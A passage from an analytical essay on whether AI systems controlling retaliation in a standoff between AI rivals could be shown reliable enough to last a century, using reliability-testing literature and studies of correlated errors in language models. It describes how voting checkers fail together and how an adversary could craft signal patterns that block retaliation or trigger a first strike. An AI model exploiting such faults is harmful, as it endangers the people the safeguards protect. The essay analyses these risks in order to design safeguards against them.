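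These figures assume no calendar risk. At 0.1 per cent a year, calendar risk alone would give a 9.5 per cent chance of failure over a century, nearly the whole 10 per cent allowance. With 1,000 crises a year, the chance of failure in each could then be no more than about one in 19 million. Calendar risk hardly affects the median in the middle case, but it becomes one of the main obstacles to a standoff lasting a century.

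A system that only just met the one-in-a-million standard would probably fail the test, because it would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in three million trials. A system would need a true failure rate of about one in 28 million to have a 90 per cent chance of passing.

### Why testing is so slow

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. The software handles ten inputs a second, and its small chance of error on each one compounds like the risk from repeated crises. To meet the target, it can make only about three errors in every million billion inputs. Engineers running one copy at normal speed would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

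Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the wait nearly enough, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing the first few faults cut the failure rate per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after engineers had removed 23 faults, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

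Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Nearly 12 times as much testing made its average time between failures less than four times as long. They also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so engineers cannot simply carry over their confidence in the old version to the new one. That is a serious problem for AI systems that keep redesigning themselves. Even if a developer's first ten versions all met the standard, a formula the paper uses for someone with no other information gives an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh will not.

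They also give a rule for predicting whether a clean record will continue. With no other evidence, a period without failure gives only even odds of another equally long. A system that has passed 100,000 simulated crises therefore has a 50 per cent chance of getting through a century's 100,000 crises, and would need to pass 900,000 to have a 90 per cent chance. This is fewer than three million because the rule gives an average chance of survival, not a limit that holds with 95 per cent confidence.

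### Copies and checkers that fail together

If engineers cannot make one system reliable enough, they might require several to agree. Suppose each of three systems wrongly votes to attack in one crisis out of 1,000, and an attack needs two votes. If their errors are independent, the group makes a mistaken attack about once in 330,000 crises. If a tenth of each system's errors are common to all three, it does so about once in 10,000 crises.

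Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish independence at this level either. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions failed independently and that the combined system was about 300 times as reliable as it really was.

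In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people separately write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 versions on a million test cases, and two or more versions failed together on 429 of them, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three versions still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. With independent failures, it would have cut the average to less than one.

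Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An instruction to retaliate against "an attack" is also ambiguous, because it leaves each system to decide whether a power cut or a network intrusion counts. Separately built systems could all make the same wrong choice.

Using different models helps only partly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by 12 models for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when all the programs came from the same model.

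As AI systems improve, each may make fewer mistakes, but a second system may catch a smaller share of those that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even when the models came from different companies.

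Designers could look for checkers that reason differently instead of just buying from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. Pairs whose text had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was about half as high in the most different pairs as in the most similar, which is a useful reduction but still leaves their errors far from independent.

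Those studies used code and exam questions, but judging a rival is closer to forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about real events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. At 0.77, averaging three equally good models removes only about 15 per cent of the error variance, compared with 53 per cent at 0.2.

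The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Spiro's measure counts caution as a shared error. Two forecasters who answer 50 per cent to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if they reason differently. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, which is more worrying. If AI systems had the same bias about attacks, adding more of them to a warning system would not remove it.

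### Millions of simulated crises

One reply to Butler and Finelli is that AI systems can rehearse crises much faster than real ones occur. Their figures partly support this. Flight software has to handle ten inputs a second, but a standoff with 1,000 crises a year has one only about every nine hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, a system with one input a month could meet their standard after 16 days of testing. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and engineers have to check the answers.

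For AI systems, the amount of testing looks manageable. At the length of Payne's games, 1,000 copies of Claude Opus 5 would get through three million simulated crises in about a month. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their earlier paper and agreed that faster, cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But they argued that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation and the method for judging the answers can be trusted.

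Three million runs may not be three million independent trials. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues produced about 380,000 responses from 151 basic scenarios. If a system always handled a given scenario the same way, three million runs of those scenarios would amount to only 151 trials. Even with no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 2 per cent.

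A more serious difficulty is that the real rival may behave unlike the simulated one. Suppose 1 per cent of real crises are of a kind the simulation leaves out, and the system fails in one in 1,000 of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the limit, however many simulated crises it has passed. The chance of lasting a century would be about 37 per cent. To keep that chance at 90 per cent, the simulation could leave out no more than about one real crisis in 1,000, even if the system were perfect in all the others. Nobody could confirm before the standoff began that the simulation left out so few.

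An intelligent opponent makes this worse because it can look for faults that testing missed. A fault that chance would trigger once in a billion crises would almost certainly not appear in three million random trials. But a rival that discovered a pattern of signals that stopped the system from retaliating could deliberately produce it and then attack. A third party that wanted a war could look for a pattern that made the system strike first. Engineers can have other AI systems search for such faults, which is probably a better use of computing power than more random trials, but they can't calculate a failure rate from a search that finds nothing.

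Mathematical proof can help with narrower tasks. Engineers might prove that no single copy of a system can launch an attack without a valid approval from another. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. A proof that approval is required would not show that the approving copy had understood the rival correctly.

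Littlewood and Strigini also suggested designing a system's surroundings so that safety does not depend on nearly perfect software. They cited British guidance for nuclear power stations, which told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. If AI systems failed once in every 10,000 crises, 1,000 crises a year would mean a failure rate of about 10 per cent a year, close to the middle case. With ten crises a year, the same systems would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, and engineers could demonstrate the required reliability with about 28,000 failure-free trials. Preventing crises therefore looks more achievable than making systems 100 times as reliable, and the reliability it requires would be much easier to check.

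### How low the risk should be

A 90 per cent chance of lasting a century is an arbitrary target, and it accepts a one-in-ten chance of disaster. In an attempt to be less arbitrary, a 1955 US Army study proposed limits for accidental nuclear explosions derived from how often natural disasters of similar severity had struck the United States. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* examines a declassified 1957 military report that reproduced these limits but called them debatable. For a weapon of more than ten megatons, the limit was one accident in 100,000 years.

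Hellman inferred that the expected number of deaths should be no higher than the number from natural disasters, about 500 Americans a year. If a full-scale nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans, its yearly probability could then be at most

500 / 100,000,000 = 1 in 200,000,

or 0.0005 per cent. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, he estimated that the real risk was at least 100 times higher, and possibly 1,000 times.

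Hellman does not necessarily accept the comparison with natural disasters. According to the 1957 report, people would see natural disasters as unavoidable but blame the military and scientists for a nuclear accident, which is a reason for a stricter limit. The calculation also leaves out deaths in other countries and any extra weight for the loss of future generations.

The middle case exceeds this limit by a factor of about 18,000, and even the long-lived case exceeds it by a factor of 190. With 1,000 crises a year, meeting the limit would require no more than one failure in 200 million crises. Demonstrating that rate would take about 600 million trials without a failure.

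The limit depends on how many people would die. A war between AI systems that mainly destroyed data centres might kill far fewer people than a nuclear war. Under Hellman's method, the limit for an attack that killed 100,000 Americans is a risk of 0.5 per cent a year. The long-lived case would meet that limit, but the risk in the middle case would still be about 18 times too high.

Hellman also suggested in 2020 that the acceptable yearly risk might fall over time, because a risk too high to accept for a century might be acceptable for a decade. If two AI rivals had a firm agreement to end their standoff in five years, they would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 47,000 crises to have a 90 per cent chance of reaching that date. Engineers could demonstrate that rate with about 142,000 failure-free trials, if the simulated crises were realistic enough.
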